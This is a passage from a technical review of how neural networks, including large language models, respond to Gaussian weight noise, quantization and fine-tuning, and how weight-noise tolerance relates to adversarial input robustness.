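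They then trained networks to resist deliberately chosen changes to their weights, with a penalty on the loss gradient or directly on the loss at the perturbed weights. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-34's accuracy under a chosen perturbation of length 0.2 was 71.4% after ordinary training and 87.9% after this training. Its accuracy without perturbation also rose, from 94.3% to 96.1%. These results don't establish how well the networks tolerate random noise, because the perturbations were chosen.

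Later experiments by Jacobson and colleagues found, contrary to what the 2020 results might suggest, that random noise is quite harmful at the levels they studied for analog hardware, and that training against an approximate worst case, as SAM does, doesn't necessarily give the best protection against it. SAM's uphill step is short and follows one direction, while a strong random perturbation moves the weights much farther, to places where the local gradient may no longer be informative.

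### Training for analog chips

Work on analog hardware usually assumes that training noise should match the noise of the chip. In *Noisy Machines*, Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020) tested this approach with simulated Gaussian weight noise, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They limited each layer's weights to two standard deviations on either side of zero and set the noise to a fraction of that range. At their highest level, 6% of the range, the noise was about a quarter of the weights' standard deviation.

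Accuracy without noise was 74.9%. At the highest noise level, it fell to 46.3% for the ordinary network and to 65.3% for one retrained with matching noise. Adding distillation raised the retrained network's accuracy to 67.5%. In distillation, the noisy copy of the network learned from the noise-free network's class probabilities as well as from the correct labels.

The limit on the weights was important because, without it, training with noise of fixed size quickly enlarged the weights, which made the noise relatively smaller. This improves accuracy in a simulation, but it wouldn't help on a chip whose noise grows with the range of weights it has to store.

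A similar problem affects two 2025 studies that add noise to the signals between layers instead of to the weights. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* measures the noise level at which accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls halfway to chance. Matched training raised this level from 0.49 to 3.02 for ResNet-18 and from 0.15 to 2.96 for VGG-11, another image classifier. Training with 4-bit rounding but no added noise raised it only to 0.67 for ResNet-18.

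Those gains are much larger than any in the studies of weight noise, but they aren't directly comparable. Signal noise of fixed size matters less if the network enlarges its signals, whereas the error from weight noise grows with a layer's input. The figure of 3.02 also comes from more than one network, because the training noise was changed to match each test level.

A real chip's noise changes with temperature and age, and differs between chips. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, therefore tested networks on simulated signal noise from 0.1 to 3.0. A network trained at one fixed level did well near that level and worse elsewhere. They instead drew a new noise level for each training image from a normal distribution, so that one training run included both weak and strong noise.

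Performance here is the area under the curve of accuracy against noise, as a percentage of the area obtained by retraining for each noise level. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a reference noise level of 0.5, varying the noise raised this relative area from 58.6% to 86.5%. With a reference level of 0.3, it rose only from 48.1% to 51.8%. In a separate test on LeNet-5, a small classifier, SAM did better than ordinary training but worse than both 4-bit rounding and training with noise.

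Small mismatches between the training noise and the actual noise matter much less. Zhou and colleagues set the weight noise to 10% of the weight range and let that level vary by 10% or 20% over time or between weights. A ResNet-32 retrained with noise kept an accuracy of 91.8% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 in every case. Together with the results of Jacobson and colleagues, this suggests that a rough estimate of the weight noise is enough, and that it is better to train with too much noise than too little.

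Training on the chip itself avoids the need for a noise model. Klein (2025) describes this method in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*. The chip computes the network's outputs during training, which exposes the network to the chip's actual errors. This compensates well for the faults of a particular device, but the speed and availability of the hardware limit the method's use. Klein therefore also built a detailed model of BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip.

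*ASSERT* (2026), which studies image generators rather than classifiers, bases its noise model on measurements from several physical chips. The model adds noise to each weight, with a variance that depends on the weight's size, and separate noise to each layer's output. If other chips behave similarly, a test with only one kind of noise leaves out part of the disturbance.

### Flat training before rounding

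Rounding can be tested without special hardware, because software can apply exactly the rounding that a deployed network would use. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* compares four ways of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 before rounding its weights and signals to 4 bits. One of them, weight averaging, takes the mean of the weights from many late training steps and tends to find flatter minima.

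| Training | Full precision | After 4-bit rounding | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.5% | 2.9 |
| Weight averaging | 80.4% | 77.2% | 3.2 |
| Noise modeled on rounding errors | 79.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 |
| Both | 79.5% | 78.5% | 1.0 |

Weight averaging improved accuracy after rounding only because it improved accuracy before rounding, and the averaged network lost slightly more accuracy to rounding than the ordinary one. Noise reduced the accuracy lost to rounding. These differences need confirmation because they are small, the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, and it still contains placeholder text.

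Xia, Pang and Sabir (2026) develop the method further in *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models*. They again fit a normal distribution to the rounding errors. Because the errors don't average to zero, the method perturbs the weights by the difference between the current draw from this distribution and the previous one. This cancels the mean. If the two draws are independent, it also doubles the variance, so at full strength the network trains on noise with a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of the modeled errors, much as Jacobson and colleagues would recommend.

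For ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights and 4-bit signals, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%, while the trace of the loss Hessian fell from 9,061 to 2,359 and its largest eigenvalue from 347 to 55. Xia and colleagues describe the link between flatness and tolerance as a correlation, not proof of causation. Their caution is justified because the extra training also included signal noise and weight averaging, and accuracy rose by less than two points even though the trace fell almost fourfold.

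Flatness can also fail to predict the effect of coarse rounding. Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, rounded the weights of 154 saved versions of Pythia-160m, a small language model, from different stages of its training. Rounding to 4 bits raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11% near the middle of training and by 517% at the end, although perplexity without rounding had barely changed. Rounding to 8 bits never raised perplexity by as much as 1%. Armstrong reports that such large increases can occur even when the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is close to zero.

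This may happen because the Hessian describes the loss only very close to the trained weights, and 4-bit rounding may move them beyond that region. The Hessian's trace can also be large even when its largest eigenvalue is small, because the trace sums 160 million eigenvalues, one for each parameter. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) found only a modest benefit from flat training in other small language models. For Pythia-70M trained with the AdamW optimizer, SAM reduced the rise in perplexity after 4-bit rounding from 11.1% to about 10.4%. It didn't help when the base optimizer was SGD.

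### Accuracy is not the output gradient

None of these studies tested whether training reduced the output gradient. Jacobson and colleagues measured loss gradients and the rise in the loss under perturbation, and Xia and colleagues measured the Hessian of the loss. These quantities can be small in a confident classifier even when its scores are sensitive to weight noise.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring the outputs themselves. They split the average squared error of a noisy network into two parts:

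average squared error = variance of the output under noise + squared error of the average output.

They estimated both from 100 noisy copies of a small network trained on handwritten digits. The variance became the larger part once the noise reached about 60% of the weights' standard deviation. However, the outputs were class probabilities rather than raw scores. The network also had ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with noise changes how much the outputs are disturbed.

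We can't tell from accuracy under noise whether training with noise shrank the margin's gradient, because that accuracy depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient's length. Training could improve this ratio by shrinking the gradient, widening the margin, or both. If it only widened the margin, the classifier would make steadier decisions even though the same noise moved its scores as far as before.

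## How do large language models respond to Gaussian weight noise?

Large language models' benchmark scores barely drop under weak Gaussian weight noise, then disappear over a fairly narrow range of stronger noise. Prediction error changes more smoothly, and in several experiments longer pretraining made it more sensitive to noise. Weak noise can also change many individual answers while the average score stays almost the same.

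### Steady scores, then collapse

Chen and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. For each plot, they drew one Gaussian vector and added it to the weights at increasing scale. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed. The researchers call the stable region a basin.

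Their coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B show how abrupt the collapse is.

| σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

The model loses 14 points before the steep fall begins, so the floor of this basin isn't quite flat. Other abilities were steadier at low noise, with no change in the safety score up to σ = 0.001 or in the mathematics and general knowledge scores up to 0.0015. The basin's width also depends on the model. The safety score withstood as much noise as the general knowledge score in Llama and Qwen, but much less in Mistral.

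A single draw of noise might be unrepresentative, so Chen and colleagues also tested many random directions on the safety benchmark. They conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.02 the figure is 65%.

These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The coding score is already zero at 0.006, and the description of the test mentions scales only up to 0.003. The paper also gives the noise level in its smoothing example as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The numbers would be consistent if the levels in the direction test were ten times too large, though this is a guess. The 90% result would then apply at σ = 0.001, the level up to which the safety score stayed constant in the raw data. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result is better evidence that most directions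 behave alike than of tolerance to noise at σ = 0.01.

The remaining directions can do far more damage. When Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for a harmful direction of the same length, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. This is unsurprising, because the worst-case first-order effect is larger than the random one by a factor of √d, which is about 84,000 for seven billion parameters.

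Larger models had wider basins. The smallest of six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no recognizable basin, and its scores declined smoothly. The 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Comparisons between families are less reliable because σ is an absolute size. In the same paper, noise of σ = 0.01 hardly affected a GPT-2 model with only 127 million parameters, although Qwen2.5-7B could no longer write working code at σ = 0.006. The tests also differed, since the GPT-2 experiment measured prediction error on ordinary text.

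Relative noise gives a better idea of how much disturbance these models can tolerate. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) added noise to OLMo3-7B with a standard deviation proportional to the root-mean-square of the parameters. The pooled score on its benchmarks fell from 49.8% to 45.9% at 10% noise and to 29.2% at 20% noise. Doubling the noise made the drop in score about five times as large, which is consistent with a steepening decline, but two noise levels aren't enough to locate a threshold.

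### Training a language model with weight noise

Chen and colleagues also pretrained the 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model with random weight perturbation at σ = 0.01. After 300,000 steps, its loss on the pretraining text was 2.97, slightly worse than the 2.94 of a model trained with the standard optimizer AdamW. They then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. Loss on the original text rose by 0.40, to 3.37, for the model trained with noise and by 0.55, to 3.49, for the other, so noise training reduced forgetting by about 27%. In a separate comparison, the model trained with noise learned the new task about as fast as the ordinary one.

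Shorter runs of 40,000 steps also included SAM and a form of dropout that multiplies the signals between layers by random factors close to 1. The table gives the loss on the original text after adding noise to the weights and after fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web pages. Distance is how far fine-tuning moved the parameters.

| Pretraining | No change | Noise, σ = 0.01 | Noise, σ = 0.035 | Fine-tuning, distance 1.1 | Fine-tuning, distance 3.9 |
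|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 7.41 | 4.90 | 8.53 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 5.01 | 3.26 | 8.26 |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.10 | 4.97 | 6.73 | 10.42 |
| Weight noise, 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 6.69 |

Training with noise of 0.01 protected well against noise more than three times as strong. SAM did slightly better than weight noise after the shorter fine-tuning distance and worse after the longer one. The pattern was similar in image classifiers, where SAM did better under weak noise and worse under strong noise.

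The same figures are evidence against treating the harm from Gaussian noise as an upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning. Noise with σ = 0.01 has length 113 in this model and raised the AdamW model's loss by 0.08. Fine-tuning on ordinary web pages moved the parameters only a hundredth as far but raised the loss by 1.85. The dropout model tolerated noise better than the AdamW model but forgot more during fine-tuning, which is an exception to the strict correspondence Chen and colleagues describe, in which less damage from noise means less forgetting.

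Distance alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how fine-tuning will affect a large model. One pass over Alpaca moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of 3.1, compared with about 251 for noise at σ = 0.003. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights further in the same direction, up to the distances they used for noise, the stable region was narrower than in random directions. Fine-tuning on data more like the original training set gave a stable region similar to that in random directions. Harmful training data removed safety behavior much sooner, while other abilities remained.

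### Longer pretraining can increase sensitivity

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* examined how the effect of noise changes with the amount of pretraining. Its controlled experiments used models of 15 to 90 million parameters, trained from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The noise variance was proportional to the variance of the initial weights, so the absolute size of the noise didn't depend on how long a model had trained. At a given noise level, the more tokens a model was pretrained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

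More pretraining also improves the model before any noise is added, so perplexity under noise first fell and then rose as pretraining continued. With stronger noise, the rise began after fewer pretraining tokens. The paper calls this rise catastrophic overtraining.

A simple linear model shows how both effects can come from the same learning process. Suppose that a product of two d × d matrices, W₁W₂, has to match a target matrix with singular values s₁ > s₂ > …, which measure the strength of separate patterns in the task. Starting from small weights, training learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first. If it has learned n patterns and divided each one's strength evenly between the two matrices, noise with standard deviation γ in every weight gives the average squared error

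Σ_{i>n} sᵢ² + 2dγ² Σ_{i≤n} sᵢ + d³γ⁴.

The first term is the error from patterns not yet learned. The second is γ² times the squared length of the output gradients, summed over all entries of the product. Learning one more pattern of strength s removes s² from the first term and adds 2dγ²s to the second, so it helps the noisy model only if s is larger than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the noisy error by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training, only patterns below the threshold remain, so more training makes the noisy model worse.

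Small language models behaved similarly when they were fine-tuned instead of perturbed with noise, even though they are not linear or trained on squared error. At the same fine-tuning learning rate, models with more pretraining lost more of their original ability. A lower fine-tuning rate could delay or prevent the decline, but sometimes the models then learned the new task less well.

The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, a public one-billion-parameter model. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2 percentage points lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was roughly level with a version pretrained on half as much text. The larger OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. By then it had been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the decline might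 appear only after much longer training.

### Does the stable region widen or shrink during training?

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, with the basin gradually widening during pretraining, and suggest that long training may make models more robust to later fine-tuning. Their evidence comes from the GPT-2 experiment, but they don't say which optimizer trained the plotted model. If it was the model trained with weight noise, that training was meant to widen the basin, and the findings may not conflict.

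The choice of measure could explain part of the difference. Margins may grow more than their sensitivity to noise, as in the classifier with doubled weights, so the same noise moves the scores farther but changes fewer answers. The model would then look more stable on a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong, but could look less stable when measured by perplexity on uncertain text. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood in Qwen2.5-7B, the basin shape disappeared and the curve became smooth.

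This explanation doesn't obviously apply to the GPT-2 experiment, where their other measurements of noise tolerance used the loss rather than right-or-wrong scores. The scaling of the curves might matter more. They usually rescale each curve so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If noise raises the loss by 0.5, that rise is 17% of a range from 5 to 8 but only 10% of a range from 3 to 8. A basin could therefore seem to widen just because the model's loss without noise fell.

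Noise scaling is a less promising explanation, because both studies used noise that stayed the same absolute size throughout training. Scaling can still affect the trend within each study, because such noise becomes relatively weaker if the weights grow. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared absolute noise with relative noise, which is scaled to the size of the weights, on checkpoints of the Pythia language models. As a measure of model complexity rose, the relative noise needed to raise the loss by 0.5 mostly fell. The pattern for absolute noise was more complicated, probably because the weights had changed in size.

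In models of 20 to 150 million parameters trained with AdamW, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* scaled the noise to the norm of each weight matrix and found that sensitivity still grew with pretraining. The use of absolute noise therefore does not fully explain the growth found in the overtraining experiments. In the linear model above, noise proportional to the current size of the weights also does more damage as training adds patterns.

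The studies used quite different lengths of training. The 40,000-step GPT-2 runs used about 160 tokens per parameter. In the overtraining experiments, a 30-million-parameter model was trained on about 130 tokens per parameter in the shortest run and more than 4,000 in the longest. If the widening figure comes from one of the 40,000-step runs, the basin might widen early in training and shrink later. Nobody has tracked both measures through a single run long enough to check this.

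The number of tokens may not be the underlying cause either. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of saved versions of five language models and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy and original next-token predictions. This measure detects changes in the output whether or not the answers stay right. Sensitivity increased during pretraining, but in Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, which trained for a long time at a constant learning rate, it stayed flat until the rate fell and then rose sharply.

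Forgetting in SmolLM after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, but acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. The sharpness-aware pretraining study supports their explanation with a controlled experiment on 60-million-parameter models, trained on the same number of tokens but with different learning-rate schedules. A higher peak rate and a shorter final decay each made the models less sensitive to weight noise, even when they slightly worsened the loss before noise was added.

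The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the longer runs in the overtraining experiments were more sensitive even though every run ended at a rate of zero. But the runs followed schedules of the same shape, so the longest trained on 32 times as many tokens at low learning rates as the shortest. This extra training at low rates could account for much of the growth in sensitivity that the paper attributes to pretraining length. Learning weak patterns is another possible cause, since in the linear model it increases sensitivity without any change in the learning rate.

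Pretraining with SAM can reduce the problem, whichever mechanism matters more. When SAM replaced AdamW in pretraining, the same 60-million-parameter models forgot 80% less after fine-tuning on computer code, with equal loss on the new task. For the larger OLMo-2-1B, the study used SAM only for the last 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. Before fine-tuning or rounding, the SAM model's average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the standard recipe. SAM reduced the drop in benchmark score by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding to 4 bits, but it didn't help after fine-tuning on texts about music.

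The study also tested whether curvature explains forgetting by comparing the actual rise in the loss with the second-order estimate ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The estimate was usually too high, and it was least accurate for models with long pretraining and for high learning rates in fine-tuning. Lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction was associated with less forgetting, but curvature measured at the original weights didn't reliably predict how much the loss would rise.

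### Random changes that improve one task

Averages over many draws can also hide large differences between them. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and scored each noisy copy on several tasks. Many copies of the larger models did better than the original on some tasks and worse on others. The share of copies that beat the original by a given margin grew with model size. Gan and Isola call such a neighborhood of specialized copies a thicket.

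These results qualify the claim that scores inside a basin don't change. Both studies tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics benchmark, GSM8K. Chen and colleagues saw no change in the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score over a range of noise that includes σ = 0.001. But the raw figures from Chen and colleagues follow one random direction, while Gan and Isola tried hundreds.

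To measure specialization, Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks and calculated how strongly the rankings agreed. Agreement was weaker in larger models. This is consistent with specialization but doesn't establish it, because chance would also produce weak agreement. If all copies were equally good and differed only in which questions they happened to get right, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated.

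A small experiment with curves instead of text suggests that varied training data affects how a network responds to weight noise. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curves, such as waves and straight lines, and then added noise to its weights. The noisy copies continued the same line in many different ways. Noise had little effect on a network trained only on straight lines or on an untrained network.

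Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, uses this variation. It creates up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, keeps the ones that score best on a small set of examples (typically 50 copies), and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, but each answer requires running 50 models. Gan and Isola acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

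Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and asked whether they required changing the weights at all. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, full weight noise with selection and voting raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 66.6% to 90.8%. Disturbing a single component of the model's first block of layers recovered at least 85% of that gain.

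They then left the weights unchanged and gave each copy its own random vector of biases, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. They added this vector to the copy's output scores at every step and for every question. They also tried ordinary random sampling of answers followed by a vote, without selecting any copies.

| Task | Original model | Weight noise | Random output biases | Sampling and voting |
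|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| MBPP, programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| USPTO, chemistry | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

The weight-noise results in the table used 5,000 copies, while the output-bias results used only 1,000. When both methods used 5,000 under the original test conditions, they were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Sampling and voting alone did about as well on several tasks for this strong model, but weaker models also needed the selection step. The gains therefore don't require specialists among the nearby weights, though Dufour and colleagues say such specialists may still exist.

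The first-order estimate helps explain why weight noise and output biases can have similar effects. A fixed bias shifts the output scores by the same amount for every input. The shift from weight noise, Jε, depends on the input, but inputs with similar output gradients get nearly the same shift from one draw of noise.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector per layer and added it to the layer's output as a constant shift, the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters. They suggest that random weight noise sometimes pushes a model into a state where it uses an ability it already has. Because their vectors were trained, the result shows that a suitable constant shift is enough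 to produce this gain, but not how often random noise produces such a shift.

Voting can improve on the copies' individual scores only if their answers differ. For example, if three copies each fail on a different third of the questions, each scores 67%, but the majority is right every time. To the extent that RandOpt's gains come from voting, they are evidence that small weight noise changes many answers, even when the typical copy scores about as well as the original.

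Weight noise can change the wording of a model's responses without changing its safety score. Chen and colleagues gave the same harmful request to Qwen2.5-7B and to nine noisy copies, always choosing the most probable next token so that only the weight noise could cause differences. Every copy refused, so the safety score was perfect throughout, but the wording of the refusals and the reasons in them differed. One also included advice on protecting data.

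## Does tolerance of weight noise protect against changed inputs?

Tolerance of weight noise gives some protection against very small input changes near the training examples, because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input. It gives little protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network fail. The loss can even be extremely flat at an input that the network gets wrong.

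### How a weight change can imitate an input change

Let the first layer compute Wx + b. Changing the input by Δx adds WΔx to this result. The weight change

U = WΔx xᵀ/‖x‖²

has the same effect at x, because Ux = WΔx. All later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the output changes by the same amount, however large the change is. The length of U is at most ‖W‖₂‖Δx‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖₂ is again the spectral norm. A network that tolerates every first-layer weight change of length up to R at input x therefore also tolerates every input change of length up to R‖x‖/‖W‖₂.

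Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive the same link for gradients. Let s be the backpropagated signal at the first layer. The output's gradient with respect to W is sxᵀ, which has length ‖s‖‖x‖. Its gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀs, which has length at most ‖W‖₂‖s‖. Therefore

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂‖∇_W f‖/‖x‖.

In the four-parameter network with x = 2 and w = 1, the derivative of the output is 1.6 with respect to w and 0.8 with respect to x. The bound on the derivative with respect to x is 1 × 1.6/2 = 0.8, which is exact because the layer has only one weight.

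For a perfect fit under squared error, the trace of the loss Hessian is the average squared output gradient, so a flat minimum also limits the input gradients:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W‖₂²/minᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) tr(H).

If the small network fits its single example perfectly, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 10.45/4 = 2.61. The right side is larger because the trace also includes the other three parameters. For the rescaled copy with w = 10, which computes the same function, the left side is still 0.64 but the right side is over 15,000.

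Ma and Ying argue that ordinary training rarely produces such unbalanced layers, because gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the balance between neighboring layers. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the norm of W rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had almost leveled off by step 20,000. They also trained this architecture and the image classifier VGG-11 with different learning rates and batch sizes. For both architectures, networks with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients.

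### Using all the layers

In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) extend the result to networks with several outputs. For each training example, they measure the largest factor by which the network can stretch a very small input change, then average over the examples. Their bound replaces the shortest input in the formula with an average over all inputs, so one unusually dark image no longer determines the bound.

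The norm of the first layer still appears in front of the trace and can hide the effect of flatness. They therefore also add up the output's sensitivities to the input of each layer, and bound the sum by

√[(1/n) Σᵢ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₂²/‖hₗ(xᵢ)‖²] · √tr(H),

where hₗ(xᵢ) is the vector entering layer l for example i. In the four-parameter network, the output has a sensitivity of 0.8 to the input and 0.8 to the hidden unit's value. The sum is 1.6 and the bound is 1.92. For the input alone, the bound is 1.62, about twice the true sensitivity of 0.8.

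The experiments used 100 trained networks for each of several combinations of architecture and data set. The sensitivity to the input rose with the trace, but in some cases it was negatively correlated with its bound because the first-layer factor varied so much. The network-wide sensitivity was always positively correlated with its bound.

They also examined 181 pretrained vision transformers and found that models with lower adaptive sharpness generally had lower input sensitivity, relative to the size of the input. Some model families were clear exceptions, and the correlation disappeared without the corrections for scale. These results support a connection between sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs, but only for very small changes.

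### Why the protection is local

An input gradient describes the output only near the point where it is computed. At x = −1 the hidden unit of the four-parameter network is off, so the input gradient is zero, but if x rises above −0.5, the unit switches on and the output rises with slope 0.8.

Ma and Ying extend their bound to a neighborhood of each training input by assuming that the weight gradient doesn't grow too much when the weights move a short distance. The neighborhood's radius is that distance times ‖x‖/‖W‖₂, and the theorem doesn't bound the effect of larger input changes. The bound is also loose. Its simplest form contains a factor of 2√(nd/α) for n examples, d parameters and step size α, which is about 490,000 for 60,000 examples, 100,000 parameters and a step size of 0.1. Versions based on higher moments of the gradients can have a much smaller factor, but they assume that training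 is stable in those moments too.

Flatness also limits the input gradient only on average over examples. With 50,000 training images, a single image's gradient could be up to 224 times the root-mean-square bound.

Tolerance of random noise is weaker still, because the argument requires tolerance of the particular weight change U. Suppose each image has 3,072 values of size about 1, so its length is about 55, and the first layer has 1,000 units and a spectral norm of 2. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 in this layer has length 17.5 and changes the output with standard deviation 0.55‖s‖. An attacker who moves the image by 1, less than 2% of its length, can change the output by up to 2‖s‖, or 3.6 standard deviations. The weight change that imitates this attack has length at most 0.036, nearly 500 times shorter than the noise, and random draws would almost never reveal how harmful it is.

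A network can also become more tolerant of weight noise without becoming more robust to changed inputs. For example, if a linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x, doubling w doubles the σ it tolerates, as in the earlier ReLU network with doubled weights. But this doesn't change |w·x|/‖w‖, the length of the shortest input change that reverses the decision.

### Evidence from adversarial training and data augmentation

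An early study, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), found a strong correlation between flatness and robustness, but it used a special kind of flatness. The study examined adversarial training, in which an attack alters the images as the network learns from them. The networks were mostly ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, and the attack could change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range.

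They measured the loss on attacked test images, then added random noise to the weights and measured it again with a new attack. The noise in each layer could be up to half as long as the layer's weight vector. They defined flatness by the average rise in the attacked loss, with a smaller rise meaning a flatter minimum. For a worst-case version, they searched for harmful weight changes at most 0.075% as long as each layer's weight vector.

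| Training | Error under attack | Rise with random weight noise | Rise with worst-case weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With label smoothing | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| With worst-case weight perturbation | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With additional unlabeled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

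Across all the models, the attacked loss had a correlation of 0.85 with its average rise but only 0.54 with its worst-case rise. The flattest network in the table was not the most robust, so flatness can't be the only factor.

The study doesn't show that ordinary tolerance of weight noise protects against attacks on the inputs. Every network had adversarial training, and the flatness measure included an attack on the inputs. Stutz and colleagues say that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness. They also found no correlation between robustness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Rescaling one network changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the scale factor, without affecting the network's robustness.

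Data augmentation provides a different test because it trains a network on altered images not designed as attacks. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) generalize the link between weight and input changes beyond the first layer. For each example and each small input change, they construct a parameter change that gives the same output. The length of this parameter change is at most the length of the input change times a ratio of singular values of the two Jacobians. They argue that training on altered images all around each original should lead to flatter minima and better performance on changed data.

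Their flatness theorem is weaker than this argument suggests. It guarantees only that the least flat solution that fits the augmented data perfectly is at least as flat as the least flat one that fits the original data perfectly. The two can be equally flat, and the theorem doesn't determine which solution training will find.

Yoo and Yoon measured how far five augmentation methods move images from the originals. On CIFAR-100, AugMix often produces nearby images, RandAugment and PixMix do so less often, and DeepAugment and StyleAug almost never do. Yoo and Yoon then tested networks trained with each method on corrupted images, adversarial attacks and images in new styles. Methods that produce many nearby images tended to improve robustness across these tests, while the others rarely helped with all of them. This pattern fits the theory, but training on nearby images could improve robustness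 directly, with flatter minima as a side effect. The methods also differ in many ways besides distance.

### Attacked images in flat regions

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, followed the curvature of the loss while an attack was under way. Their measure uses only the weights of the last layer. If h is the vector entering that layer, W is now the layer's weight matrix and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, then the measure for one image is

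κ = ‖W‖²‖h‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where ‖W‖ is the length of W as a vector. This is a simplified form of relative flatness, and lower values mean a flatter loss.

Walter and colleagues trained four types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked them in ten steps, each changing the image to raise the loss. κ rose at first, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high, so the attacked images ended up in very flat regions. They call such a region the "Uncanny Valley".

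The formula explains this path because its sum is large near a decision boundary and almost vanishes once the network is confident, as in the trace formula of Taleghani and colleagues. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a confident mistake looks as flat as a confident correct answer.

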